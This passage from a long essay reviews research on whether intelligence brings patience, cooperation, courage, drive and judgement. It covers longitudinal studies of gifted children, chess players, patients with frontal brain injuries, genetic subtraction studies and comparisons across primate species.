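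*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined earlier studies and found that more intelligent people tended to be more patient, with a correlation of about 0.23. Given that correlation, the best guess for someone with an IQ of 130 is the 68th percentile in patience. Stanek and Ones found a much weaker correlation, 0.01, between intelligence and self-control as people described it in themselves.

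The difference may arise because the choice is partly an arithmetic problem. Turning $1,000 into $4,000 in ten years takes a return of about 15% a year, far more than a savings account pays. Someone who works this out has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on willpower. Someone who owes money at 25% interest has an equally good reason to take the money now. The task therefore measures calculation and circumstances as well as self-control. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues describe the reason for the link as uncertain and investigate whether working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, helps to explain it.

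Arithmetic and mistakes also complicate research on risk. A risk-averse person might take a guaranteed $50 over a coin toss that pays $110 or nothing. In *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, Lilleholt (2019) combined 97 studies of choices like this one, in which people can only gain. He also combined 41 studies of gambles that mix gains and losses, and 12 in which people can only lose. More intelligent people were slightly less risk-averse when they could only gain, but he found no relationship in the other two cases.

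Even the weak link for gains may result from the way it was measured. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes several sets of choices. The correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability was positive in some sets and negative in others. They suggest that people with lower ability make more random choices.

A cautious person might prefer the safe option in eight questions out of ten. If that person answered half the questions by tossing a coin, they would pick the safe option only six or seven times on average, and so look bolder than they are. If the gambles were more generous, the same person might prefer the safe option in only two questions out of ten. Tossing a coin for half the questions would then raise the average number of safe choices to three or four, and the person would look more timid than they are.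 A researcher could therefore make less intelligent people look either reckless or fearful by choosing different gambles.

Lilleholt concludes that attitudes to risk may be largely separate from intelligence. That seems right for small gambles, but people's choices in them may be weak evidence of how they behave when they could be hurt.

### Cooperation

People's intelligence is unrelated to how cooperative they say they are, but it is sometimes related to how cooperatively they behave in experiments. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted volunteers into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test. Members of each group then played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another for money.

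In a game of this kind, two players might earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Betrayal always pays more in a single round. But if there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts four rounds on average, and two players who always cooperate can expect $12 each. Someone who betrays at the start, and whose partner never trusts them again, can expect about $8 in total: $5 from the first round and about $3 from the rest.

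The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined.

This looks more like strategy than kindness. If intelligent people were kinder, they should have cooperated more from the start, but they didn't. The gap also disappeared when the researchers reduced the chance of another round to 50%. In the example above, that makes an early betrayal worth as much as steady cooperation, at $6 each. A kind person would have no reason to treat a partner worse because the relationship will probably be short. When the researchers compared groups that differed in agreeableness instead of intelligence, the more agreeable groups cooperated more, but the effect didn't last.

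People still benefit when their partners cooperate for selfish reasons. The experiment shows that intelligence can make a group of strangers treat one another better when they expect to meet again. It is much weaker evidence of how intelligent people treat someone who can't pay them back. Because the higher scorers played with one another, the result doesn't show that one intelligent person would cooperate more in a group whose members had learned to betray one another.

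### Courage

There is very little evidence on courage and intelligence. In the studies that Anglim and colleagues combined, people who described themselves as fearful had slightly lower intelligence scores (−0.09). But courage means acting in spite of fear, which is different from being less afraid.

The psychologist Stanley Rachman made the same distinction when he and his colleagues studied British bomb-disposal operators in the 1980s. Operators with medals for gallantry had lower heart rates during a stressful laboratory task than equally experienced operators without medals. The decorated operators may have been unusually fearless, and so needed less courage to do the same work. The study compared very few men and was designed to study fear rather than intelligence. Bomb-disposal operators must also pass demanding technical training, so they would be a poor sample for detecting an effect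 of IQ.

Reuven Gal, an Israeli military psychologist, compared soldiers decorated in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war with soldiers who received no medal. The decorated men had stood out for qualities such as devotion to duty and perseverance under stress. But medals are an unreliable measure of courage, because to win one a soldier needs an opportunity to be brave and a witness who reports it. Officers may have more of both, so if an army promotes men with high test scores, those men could win more medals without being braver.

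*Fighter I*, a US Army study published in 1957, came closer to testing the link between courage and intelligence. The researchers asked soldiers in the Korean War which of their comrades had fought well and which had fought badly. On average, the good fighters scored higher on intelligence tests. But fighting well also takes skill and judgement, and a soldier who froze because he didn't understand what was happening might have looked like a coward to the men beside him.

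A better study would follow soldiers or firefighters who had taken an intelligence test before they first faced danger, and compare those who faced similar risks and understood them equally well. Many armies already test recruits, so the difficult part would be recording fairly what each person did.

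## What becomes of intelligent people over decades

If the intelligence-plus-time argument is right, intelligent people should pull further ahead as the years pass, at least in the things they want to learn. Testing people once can't show whether they do, but a few researchers have measured people's intelligence early, usually in childhood, and found out decades later what those people had learned and achieved.

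### Investment theory

Raymond Cattell's suggestion that bookish people end up with larger vocabularies was part of a wider theory. He distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated. A child begins with some fluid intelligence and uses it on whatever holds her attention, such as French verbs or chess openings. What she once had to work out becomes something she knows. An equally able sister with different interests may grow up knowing quite different things.

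The theory implies that people who like thinking will end up knowing more. In *Investment and intellect* (2013), von Stumm and Ackerman identified 34 traits that affect how much time and effort people put into intellectual pursuits. Across 112 studies of 60,097 people, these traits had an average correlation of 0.30 with knowledge, grades and scores on college entry tests. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.58, depending on the trait and the outcome.

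One of these traits is need for cognition, the "tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful cognitive activity". *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed it together with typical intellectual engagement, a very similar trait that is closer to everyday habits such as reading. Combined, the two traits correlated 0.18 with fluid intelligence and 0.26 with crystallised intelligence. For typical intellectual engagement alone, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.35. Cattell would have expected a gap like this, since someone who reads every evening should come to know much more without necessarily reasoning much better.

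The influence could run in either direction. Curious children may seek out experiences that improve their reasoning, and children who reason well may come to enjoy hard problems because they often solve them. Schweitzer and colleagues also mention the possibility that people who enjoy thinking try harder during the test.

Studies that follow the same people over time at least show which came first. In a British study, *Correlates of Adult Vocabulary Task Performance*, mental ability at age 10 accounted for 31% of the variation in vocabulary 32 years later (a correlation of about 0.56). Adding education, occupation and how much control people felt they had over their lives as teenagers brought the total to almost half. But children who scored well at 10 probably already knew more words, so some of the correlation may reflect an early lead that lasted.

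### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and it now covers more than 5,000 people. He and his successors chose most of them by offering the SAT to pupils aged about 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). These pupils were four or five years younger than the usual SAT candidates. Few had studied algebra, so they had to reason their way through much of the mathematics.

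Easier tests can't separate pupils this able from one another, although their abilities differ widely. IQs in the top 1% run from about 137 to over 200, a range as wide as that from 74 to 137.

| Level of ability | Years tested | People | Doctorate by their mid-30s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1972–74 | 2,188 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 1976–79 | 778 | more than 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1980–83 | 501 | about 50% |

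Only about 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, even counting law and medical degrees. But the researchers tested these groups in different years, so changes over time might explain some of the increase down the table. So they also compared pupils within each of the first two groups. Those in the top quarter for mathematics earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, and more of them had high incomes or tenure at a leading university.

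*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports the same pattern for scientific and literary publications among more than 2,300 participants. It also reports that similar differences remain among people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality. So achievement keeps rising with ability far above an IQ of 120, whether or not scores on creativity tests do.

The most direct evidence about learning comes from the study's summer schools. Pupils who had scored at least 500 on either half of the SAT could complete a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who had scored 700 could complete at least twice as much. If a difference like that persisted for twenty years, it would add up to a large gap in knowledge.

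Ability still explained only part of what people achieved. By their mid-30s, 14.5% of the top 1-in-10,000 group held a patent, compared with about 1% of American adults. The researchers also followed students who in 1992 were in their first two years of graduate school at top US departments of science, mathematics and engineering, and 26.6% of them held one. Some of the first group had qualified through verbal ability, but even among those who had qualified in mathematics, the figure was only 19.0%. The graduate students had already chosen careers in which people often apply for patents, and patents don't measure achievement in fields such as law or fiction.

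*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, by Bernstein and colleagues, uses a broader standard. It counts people as eminent if by age 50 they had become, for example, full professors at research universities, executives of Fortune 500 companies, distinguished judges or award-winning writers. Of 677 people who had been precocious at 13, 12% met this standard. That rate is high for such rare achievements, but most of the group did not meet the standard.

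### Interests and hours

Participants' abilities and values at 13 helped predict the field in which they later became eminent, which fits Cattell's view that interests direct the investment. Among 563 participants who had also taken tests of spatial ability, those who later published in the humanities or social sciences had tended to be better with words than with shapes, while those who took out patents had tended to be the reverse. Mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work they had produced by age 48. Adding spatial ability raised this to 18%.

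Participants also differed in how much they wanted to work. When they were in their mid-30s, the researchers asked them how many hours a week they worked and how many they would be willing to work in their ideal job. Lubinski and Benbow report very large differences in the answers to both questions, even among people in the top 1 in 10,000. Someone who works 65 hours a week instead of 45 works about 1,000 more hours a year, or 20,000 more over two decades.

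*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) compared graduate students who became leaders in science and technology with those who didn't. The future leaders were more interested in science and less interested in other subjects, and they spent more time on their work. They also described themselves as more self-confident and dominant. The researchers recorded all this early in graduate school, so the differences can't simply be results of later success.

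This is a problem for the claim that intelligence eventually produces the other qualities. These people were exceptionally intelligent and had reached their mid-30s, yet only some were driven. Perhaps some of the others had used their intelligence to conclude that a 65-hour week wasn't worth it. They would then have had no reason to become driven, and the argument that intelligent people acquire these qualities over time assumes that they have a reason to.

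The study can't separate the effects of ability from those of opportunity, partly because Stanley wanted to help these pupils as well as observe them. A high score gave pupils access to advanced courses. Two 25-year follow-ups found that participants who had moved through school faster, or had taken more advanced work, later produced more creative work than equally able participants who hadn't. But nobody assigned pupils to these courses at random, and the keenest pupils, or those with the most determined parents, may have taken more of them.

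### Terman and the Nobel laureates he missed

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, began an earlier study of this kind in 1921. He selected 1,528 Californian children, mostly with IQs of 135 or more, and he and his successors followed them into late middle age. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys he tested and rejected, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, won the prize for physics.

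Writers often tell this story to show that IQ tests miss genius. *A Journey into Chaos*, a review of research on creativity and the brain, describes Terman's work as perhaps the strongest demonstration that creativity and high intelligence are different. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, argue that the rarity of the prize and Terman's high cut-off explain the result. Suppose one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, and every winner comes from the top 1% in IQ. A child in the top 1% would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. A group of 1,528 such children would produce 0.15 winners on average, so Terman would probably have found none even if IQ had mattered a great deal.

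Measurement error may partly explain the two rejections. On a test with a reliability of 0.9, a child whose long-run average would be 140 has about a one in seven chance of scoring below 135. Terman's test was also highly verbal, and Lubinski and Benbow think a test of mathematical reasoning would almost certainly have picked out both boys. If they are right, the rejections are better evidence against relying on one kind of test than against a link between intelligence and discovery.

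A small follow-up study more directly supports the idea that creativity tests capture something IQ tests miss. In 1959, 69 Minnesota high-school students took the psychologist Paul Torrance's creativity tests. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* reports that their scores had correlations of 0.34 to 0.48 with creative achievement seven years later, compared with 0.09 to 0.37 for intelligence, school achievement and nominations by classmates. Only two-thirds of the students, about 46, completed the follow-up, so any of these correlations could be off by more than 0.2.

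Another result from Terman's data seems to contradict the later study. Nautilus reports that the IQs of his successful men hardly differed from those of his unsuccessful men. One likely reason is range restriction, since nearly all of them had scored above 135. Lubinski and Benbow argue that researchers can detect the effects of ability within the top 1% only if they use very hard tests and large samples, and look at rare achievements. Still, in a group this able, differences in IQ did little to explain who did well by ordinary standards.

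Towards the end of his career, Terman wrote that great achievement in almost any field takes special talents backed by a lot of *g*. He also thought that interests largely determined how much people achieved and in what direction. The women in his study had the intelligence and the time to achieve more, and presumably many had the desire, but their opportunities were severely limited. Many later regretted how little they had been able to do professionally.

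### Practice at chess

Researchers can study what intelligence adds to practice more closely in chess, because every tournament player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition* explains that researchers who only compare experts at a single moment miss everyone who gave up and can't see how the remaining players became good. Following players over time avoids this problem.

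*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci et al., 2019) tracked 90 Austrian chess players through their careers, measuring practice by the number of tournament games each played. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. The University of Graz quotes co-author Roland Grabner as saying that numerical intelligence helped most, because it helps players calculate moves, and that visual-spatial thinking hardly mattered.

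Hess reports in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master* that practice alone accounted for 34% of the variation in players' ratings and intelligence alone for only 5%, but together they accounted for about 47%. Intelligence can look unimportant on its own if its main effect is to make practice more productive. For example, a player who gains three rating points per game would gain 60 points over 20 games, while a slower learner who gains two points per game would gain 120 over 60 games.

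The statistician Bruno Wiesend thinks the analysis is wrong. In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), he points out that the players took an intelligence test only once in 22 years. They were also volunteers whom the researchers had recruited by offering to tell them about their intelligence and personality, which may have appealed especially to strong players with high IQs.

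His main objection is that the model treated repeated ratings of the same player as if they were independent. With about 20 ratings each, 90 players supply some 1,800 data points, but these come from only 90 people. Ignoring this can make a lasting difference between two players look like an effect of practice. Wiesend applied the same method to 90 German players, then fitted a separate career curve for each player. With this change, playing more tournament games no longer made any difference to adults' ratings. He suspects that strong players play more because they enjoy winning.

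This is a serious objection to the estimates for practice, but it doesn't settle whether more intelligent players learn more from each game, because Wiesend's German data contained no IQ scores. The journal rejected his comment and left the paper unchanged. The finding that more intelligent players benefit more from practice is plausible but uncertain until someone reanalyses the Austrian data with a separate curve for each player.

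*Does Far Transfer Exist?* also links chess to general ability. It reports that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, and that better players score higher than weaker ones. It found little sign that learning chess improves other abilities, so the link probably exists mostly because able people take up the game and do well at it. An intelligent person who spends thirty years on chess will therefore get good at chess, but to become persuasive as well, they would have to spend some of that time dealing with people.

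### Character over a lifetime

Researchers have followed achievements such as patents and professorships for decades because they can look them up in records. Nobody keeps similar records of good advice or of people who stood up to a bully, so the long-term studies provide hardly any evidence on whether intelligent people become wiser, braver or more loving than others.

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) describes a survey of 1,650 participants about four decades after they were first tested. It asked about their families, well-being and priorities as well as their careers. Men and women reported similar satisfaction with their lives and relationships. But someone can be satisfied with a marriage that makes their spouse miserable, and the researchers had no measure of the participants' kindness or courage at 13 to compare with their adult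 lives. A participant who turned down a professorship to care for a dying parent would be counted in the main results among the 88% who did not become eminent.

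## Evidence from brain injury and genetics

In healthy people, intelligence and character develop together for decades, so it is hard to tell how far one depends on the other. But a stroke or a tumour can damage one and spare the other, which neurologists call a dissociation. When that happens, the two can't rely on entirely the same parts of the brain.

A dissociation in one patient may only mean that one task is harder than another. A car with a failing engine may manage flat roads but not hills, even though the same engine powers it on both. Similarly, a patient who passes an IQ test but can't run a business may have lost some general ability that a business demands more of. That explanation would fail if a second patient ran a business well but did badly on the test. Together, the two cases would form a double dissociation, which would be much stronger evidence that the abilities are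 separate.

Even a double dissociation only shows how a developed brain works. Children normally learn to speak by hearing others, but adults who go deaf can still talk. Someone might likewise need intelligence to acquire good judgement, but keep that judgement after losing some intelligence. Evidence from adult brain injuries therefore can't refute the claim that intelligent minds acquire other qualities with time.

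### A clever man who lost his judgement

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR. Before his illness he was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* At 35 he had a brain tumour removed, which left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and that an unwise business venture bankrupted him. His long marriage ended, a hasty relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he had to move in with his parents.

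Yet EVR did at least as well as other people on virtually every standard test of intelligence, language and attention. He also did well on tests of executive function, the processes that organise and control thinking, such as planning and inhibition. He seems to fit Aristotle's description of someone who is clever but lacks practical wisdom.

One possible explanation is that in a standard test the examiner sets the problem and says when to start and stop, so the patient doesn't have to. Researchers therefore designed less structured tasks. In one, patients had to complete a list of errands in a shopping centre, and those with ventromedial damage worked inefficiently and broke the rules. In another, they searched for a flat, but took longer than healthy people and came up with fewer workable choices.

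The best-known of these tasks is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay well but occasionally cost a lot, so anyone who keeps choosing them loses money. The other two pay less but produce a profit. Healthy people gradually move to the safer decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a risky one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the risky decks and don't sweat beforehand.

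These patients also have trouble with much simpler choices. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should prefer apples to plums, but these patients' preferences are less consistent. In one experiment, they kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Schneider and Koenigs think such results show that the damage disrupts people's sense of what things are worth.

This partly supports Yudkowsky's picture of a mind as a model that predicts results, combined with a ranking of those results, because the ranking seems to be the most impaired. But the same patients also imagine fewer future events, and the events they do imagine are closer to the present, so their predictions are impaired too. EVR kept his measured intelligence but lost part of his intelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's broad sense.

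EVR's case is a single dissociation, and a small loss of general ability might conceivably do more harm in business than on a test. A 2012 study of 344 patients by Gläscher and colleagues, described by Schneider and Koenigs, makes this less likely. Poor performance on the gambling task was associated mostly with ventromedial damage, while poor executive function was associated with damage to two other areas, one of them the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. If gambling were just the harder task, damage to the same areas should have caused both problems.

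*Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an eight-year-old with roughly the opposite pattern to EVR's. The child had damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes and had difficulty with abstraction and self-control, but kept considerable social and emotional ability. The comparison is imperfect because a young brain can reorganise itself after an injury, and an eight-year-old doesn't face adult demands such as managing a business.

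Famous cases can also mislead because doctors write up the most dramatic ones. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century American, reportedly kept his intelligence but lost his sense of responsibility after an iron rod went through his skull. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a patient with a very similar injury. Researchers tested him over eight years and found neither a change in personality nor a decline in his social life and work. Only one side of his brain was damaged, so the other side may have compensated.

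### People who start almost nothing

Damage deeper in the brain can remove initiative. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had recovered from poisoning that affected their brains. They could move almost normally and had normal intellectual abilities, but did very little unless somebody prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to start and select actions. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight more patients with similar damage who had also lost their drive but kept their intellect.

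In *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) gave the syndrome this name because patients fail to activate their own thoughts, feelings and actions. They respond normally when someone else prompts them, but typically report that their minds are empty when they are left alone. This distinguishes them from a depressed person who lies in bed worrying or a paralysed person who longs to get up.

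Patients with the syndrome have lost most of their agency. They can reason but almost never do so unless prompted, which is an extreme case of the gap between capacity and disposition. An intelligence test can't detect the loss of agency because the examiner supplies the prompt.

The opposite pattern is common. Toddlers pursue their own goals with great persistence, although they reason much less well than adults. This makes it hard to argue that initiative simply requires more general intelligence than a test does.

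Planning is a different part of agency and depends more on reasoning. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* separates people who can't start things from people who do little because they have trouble planning. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex may cause the planning problem. The two groups may look equally idle, but a written list of steps should help the poor planners more.

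*Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment on why patients with auto-activation deficit don't act. The patients squeezed a handgrip, sometimes as hard as the researchers told them to and sometimes for money, with a stronger squeeze earning more. They could adjust their grip when told to, but larger sums did little to make them squeeze harder. This result fits the proposal in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* that motivation is a separate function, which connects emotion to action.

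Very few people have such a pure form of the syndrome. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that the syndrome often comes with executive function problems, though some patients have no cognitive impairment. It also reports that patients' ability to start things for themselves doesn't recover significantly over the years. These patients have intelligence and time but lack a motive to use them, and the intelligence-plus-time argument requires all three. Healthy people who lack drive can at least decide to do something about it.

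### How much of the damage is lost intelligence?

The neuroscientist John Duncan offers a different explanation of why people with frontal damage often keep a normal IQ. According to *Binet's Error*, he thinks IQ tests partly measure knowledge, which survives the injury, while the patients lose what Cattell called fluid intelligence. He also devised a task in which people watch a rapid stream of letters and numbers while following a few simple rules. They often fail to follow the rules, even though they understand and remember them. Duncan regards keeping track of one's goals as a core part of fluid intelligence, although such a failure looks like carelessness or weak will.

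Roca, Parr, Duncan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. They gave 44 patients with frontal damage a geometric-puzzle test of fluid intelligence. The patients' average IQ was 91, compared with 104 for healthy volunteers, although the researchers estimated that both groups had averaged about 110 before the patients' injuries. To find out whether this loss was large enough to explain the patients' other difficulties, they used a statistical adjustment that amounts to comparing each patient with healthy people who solve the puzzles equally well.

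The table shows some of the results. Only 21 of the patients took part in the last four tasks.

| Task | Patients | Healthy people | Gap after adjusting for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a card-sorting rule that keeps changing (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | Not significant |
| Listing words that begin with given letters (words) | 34 | 42 | Not significant |
| Iowa Gambling Task (safe choices minus risky ones) | −1 | 14 | Not significant |
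| Explaining proverbs (score out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Remains |
| Judging whether someone in a story said something tactless (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Remains |
| Dividing 15 minutes equally among five hotel jobs (seconds away from ideal) | 585 | 319 | Remains |

The card-sorting result supports Duncan, since psychologists had long used this task to measure specific abilities such as changing strategy. A gap remains in other tasks, including those closest to everyday judgement. In the hotel task, people had to switch between unfinished jobs without being told when, and many patients spent far too long on some jobs. The unexplained difficulties were worse in patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

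Both results are uncertain. Tests measure fluid intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for a test score removes only part of the influence of intelligence, and some of the remaining gaps may reflect lost intelligence. A gap that isn't significant in a small study may also be real. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* used a similar adjustment on other frontal patients and found that a clear gap in listing words remained.

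Duncan's explanation probably doesn't cover EVR. Only three of the 21 patients had damage mainly in the lower middle region, and Roca and colleagues suggest that problems with risky choices may be more prominent in people with damage there on both sides. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, found that only certain areas of the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes (towards the top and back of the brain) matter for fluid intelligence, so people can have serious frontal damage and keep most of their fluid intelligence. Another group, cited in *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, found no sign that frontal damage harmed performance on a reasoning test made of visual patterns.

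### Emotional and general intelligence in injured veterans

Emotional skill seems to be more closely tied to intelligence. Barbey, Colom and Grafman (2012), in *Distributed neural system for emotional intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, studied 152 American Vietnam War veterans with brain injuries. They divided a three-dimensional map of the brain into small cubes and, for each cube, compared the test scores of men with and without damage there. A cube matters for a skill if men with damage there tend to do worse.

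Men with higher general intelligence tended to score higher on a test of emotional intelligence, and many of the same frontal, temporal and parietal regions mattered for both. Barbey concludes that intelligence also depends on dealing with other people. In a University of Illinois News Bureau account of his later work on social problem solving, the researchers suggest that the brain's architecture for intelligence "may be fundamentally social".

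The overlap is good evidence against two wholly separate systems, and it agrees with MacCann's finding that healthy students' emotional abilities fit under *g*. But even a small cube of brain contains many circuits, which may do different jobs, and one injury tends to destroy several neighbouring regions. Language may also account for some of the overlap, because someone who has trouble understanding questions will do worse on both tests. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence* (Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles, 2026) lists the brain's language network among the areas where damage lowered the veterans' emotional scores.

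A study of 38 injured veterans found a double dissociation within emotional intelligence. Ventromedial damage was associated with lower scores for understanding and managing emotions, and dorsolateral damage with lower scores for perceiving emotions and using them in thinking. A single score for emotional intelligence therefore hides differences that could matter in practice, such as when someone reads faces well but handles an angry colleague badly.

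### Subtracting the genetics of test scores

Injuries are rare and untidy, but everyone inherits a slightly different set of genes. In *Investigating the genetic architecture of non-cognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021) looked for genetic influences on schooling that cognitive tests don't capture. None of the people in their data had taken a test of non-cognitive traits, so they worked by elimination:

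1. They took published estimates of how strongly each of a very large number of common DNA variants goes with years of schooling. These came from about 1.1 million people.
2. They took similar estimates for performance on cognitive tests, from about 258,000 people.
3. They worked out how much of each variant's link with schooling its link with test performance would predict, and subtracted that amount.
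4. They called whatever remained "non-cognitive".

For example, suppose people with a certain genetic variant have three extra days of schooling on average, and the variant's link with test scores predicts only one of them. The other two days count as non-cognitive.

Of the genetic variation in schooling, 57% was not shared with test performance. The study's figures imply that genetic influences on schooling and on test performance correlate at about 0.657, which means they share 43% of their variation. The common genetic variants together accounted for about 12% of all the differences in how long people stayed in education, so the part not shared with test performance accounted for about 7%.

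The method can't show that non-cognitive traits are mostly independent of intelligence, because it makes the remainder independent of measured cognitive performance by construction, as Demange and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers subtract from people's weights whatever their heights predict, the remainder won't correlate with height, however closely height and weight are related. The subtraction can also hide an influence of intelligence on character. A girl whose genes make her good at reasoning may come to love learning as a result, and stay at university because she loves it. The method counts all her extra schooling as cognitive, including the part that came from her love of learning.

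However, the remainder contains some intelligence that the original tests missed. Its genetic correlation with childhood IQ was 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the cognitive part. A positive genetic correlation means that DNA variants associated with higher levels of one trait tend to be associated with higher levels of the other. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* argues that "non-cognitive" is a misnomer because a short test couldn't have captured all of intelligence. Roca and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they adjusted for fluid intelligence.

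The remainder's links with other traits are more informative, because the method doesn't fix them in advance. It had a genetic correlation of 0.52 with patience in choices about money, 0.30 with openness, and 0.13 to 0.14 with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The genetic influences on test scores also correlated with patience (0.35), but their correlations with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness were slightly negative. The genetic evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings kindness or self-discipline, though it relies on the same kind of personality questionnaires as studies of IQ in healthy people.

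The remainder is not a pure measure of good character either. It was associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anorexia, and only weakly with agreeableness and conscientiousness. It also includes anything else linked to people's genes that keeps them in education. None of these measures covers courage or wisdom.

Demange and colleagues expected the two sets of genetic influences to involve different kinds of brain cells, but found that both involved much the same kinds of neurons. Genes could therefore affect reasoning and persistence in different ways while acting on the same kinds of cells.

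### Genetic influences as children grow up

In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, Malanchini, Allegrini and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to more than 10,000 children in England and Wales. They subtracted a wider range of cognitive tests, including memory and reaction time, and defined the remainder using income and neighbourhood deprivation as well as schooling. They then gave each child two polygenic scores, one for cognitive performance and one for the non-cognitive remainder. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many DNA variants.

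The cognitive score predicted school achievement about equally well at every age, with a standardised effect of 0.24 at age 7 and 0.26 at age 16. (An effect of 0.24 means that a child one standard deviation higher on the cognitive score did 0.24 standard deviations better at school, after allowing for the non-cognitive score.) The effect of the non-cognitive score rose from 0.10 at age 7 to 0.22 at age 16, when it was almost as large as the cognitive score's.

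Malanchini and colleagues think that children increasingly choose and shape their own surroundings. A seven-year-old does what the teacher has planned, while a keen fifteen-year-old can take harder courses and read at weekends. This resembles Cattell's idea that people invest their intelligence in whatever interests them. The measure of achievement also changed, from teachers' ratings to examination results at 16, and months of revision may improve examination results more than they improve ratings.

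Family background explains part of the effect. Children with high non-cognitive scores tend to have parents with similar genes, who may also provide more books and a quieter home. Siblings share a home but inherit different random mixes of their parents' genes, so Malanchini and colleagues compared twins within the same family. In this comparison, the non-cognitive effects were about half as large, but they still rose from 0.06 at age 7 to 0.15 at age 16.

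The children's own questionnaires suggest an even steeper rise. After the researchers allowed for cognitive ability, the effect of attitudes to learning on achievement grew from 0.10 at age 9 to 0.58 at age 16. But the questionnaires changed between those ages, and at 16 pupils had to say whether they agreed with the statement "I am clever". Pupils who get good marks are more likely to agree, so some of this link probably reflects the effect of achievement on attitudes. The polygenic scores don't have this problem, because good marks can't change a child's DNA.

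## Comparisons between animal species

Research on IQ, brain injuries and genes is about differences between people, so it can't test a claim about what separates humans from mice. Biologists can come closer to testing it by comparing species. If creativity, patience and kindness all came with intelligence, more intelligent species should have more of each.

### Intelligence across primates

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of primate research and counted reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use and the extraction of hidden food. They took a fifth count, of deception, from an existing collection. Because scientists write far more about chimpanzees than about most monkeys, the researchers adjusted the counts for how much each species had been studied.

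Across 62 non-human species, those with high counts for one of the five behaviours tended to have high counts for the others. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation, compared with the 20% to 30% expected if the five measures were unrelated.

Innovation, the closest of the five measures to creativity, correlated with the others at between 0.51 and 0.60, at least twice the average correlation between intelligence and creativity tests in people. But primate species differ from one another far more than people do, and each count combines many animals, which removes some of the noise. The result therefore doesn't show that the more intelligent monkeys in a troop are also more inventive.

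Related species are not independent evidence either. If one ancestor became both inventive and deceptive, all its descendants might inherit both traits, and treating each species separately would count one event many times. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis using differences between branches of the family tree. The factor's share fell to 53%, and its link with deception, already the weakest of the five, weakened further. They concluded that high intelligence had evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Four separate cases make a coincidence less likely, but four is still a small number.

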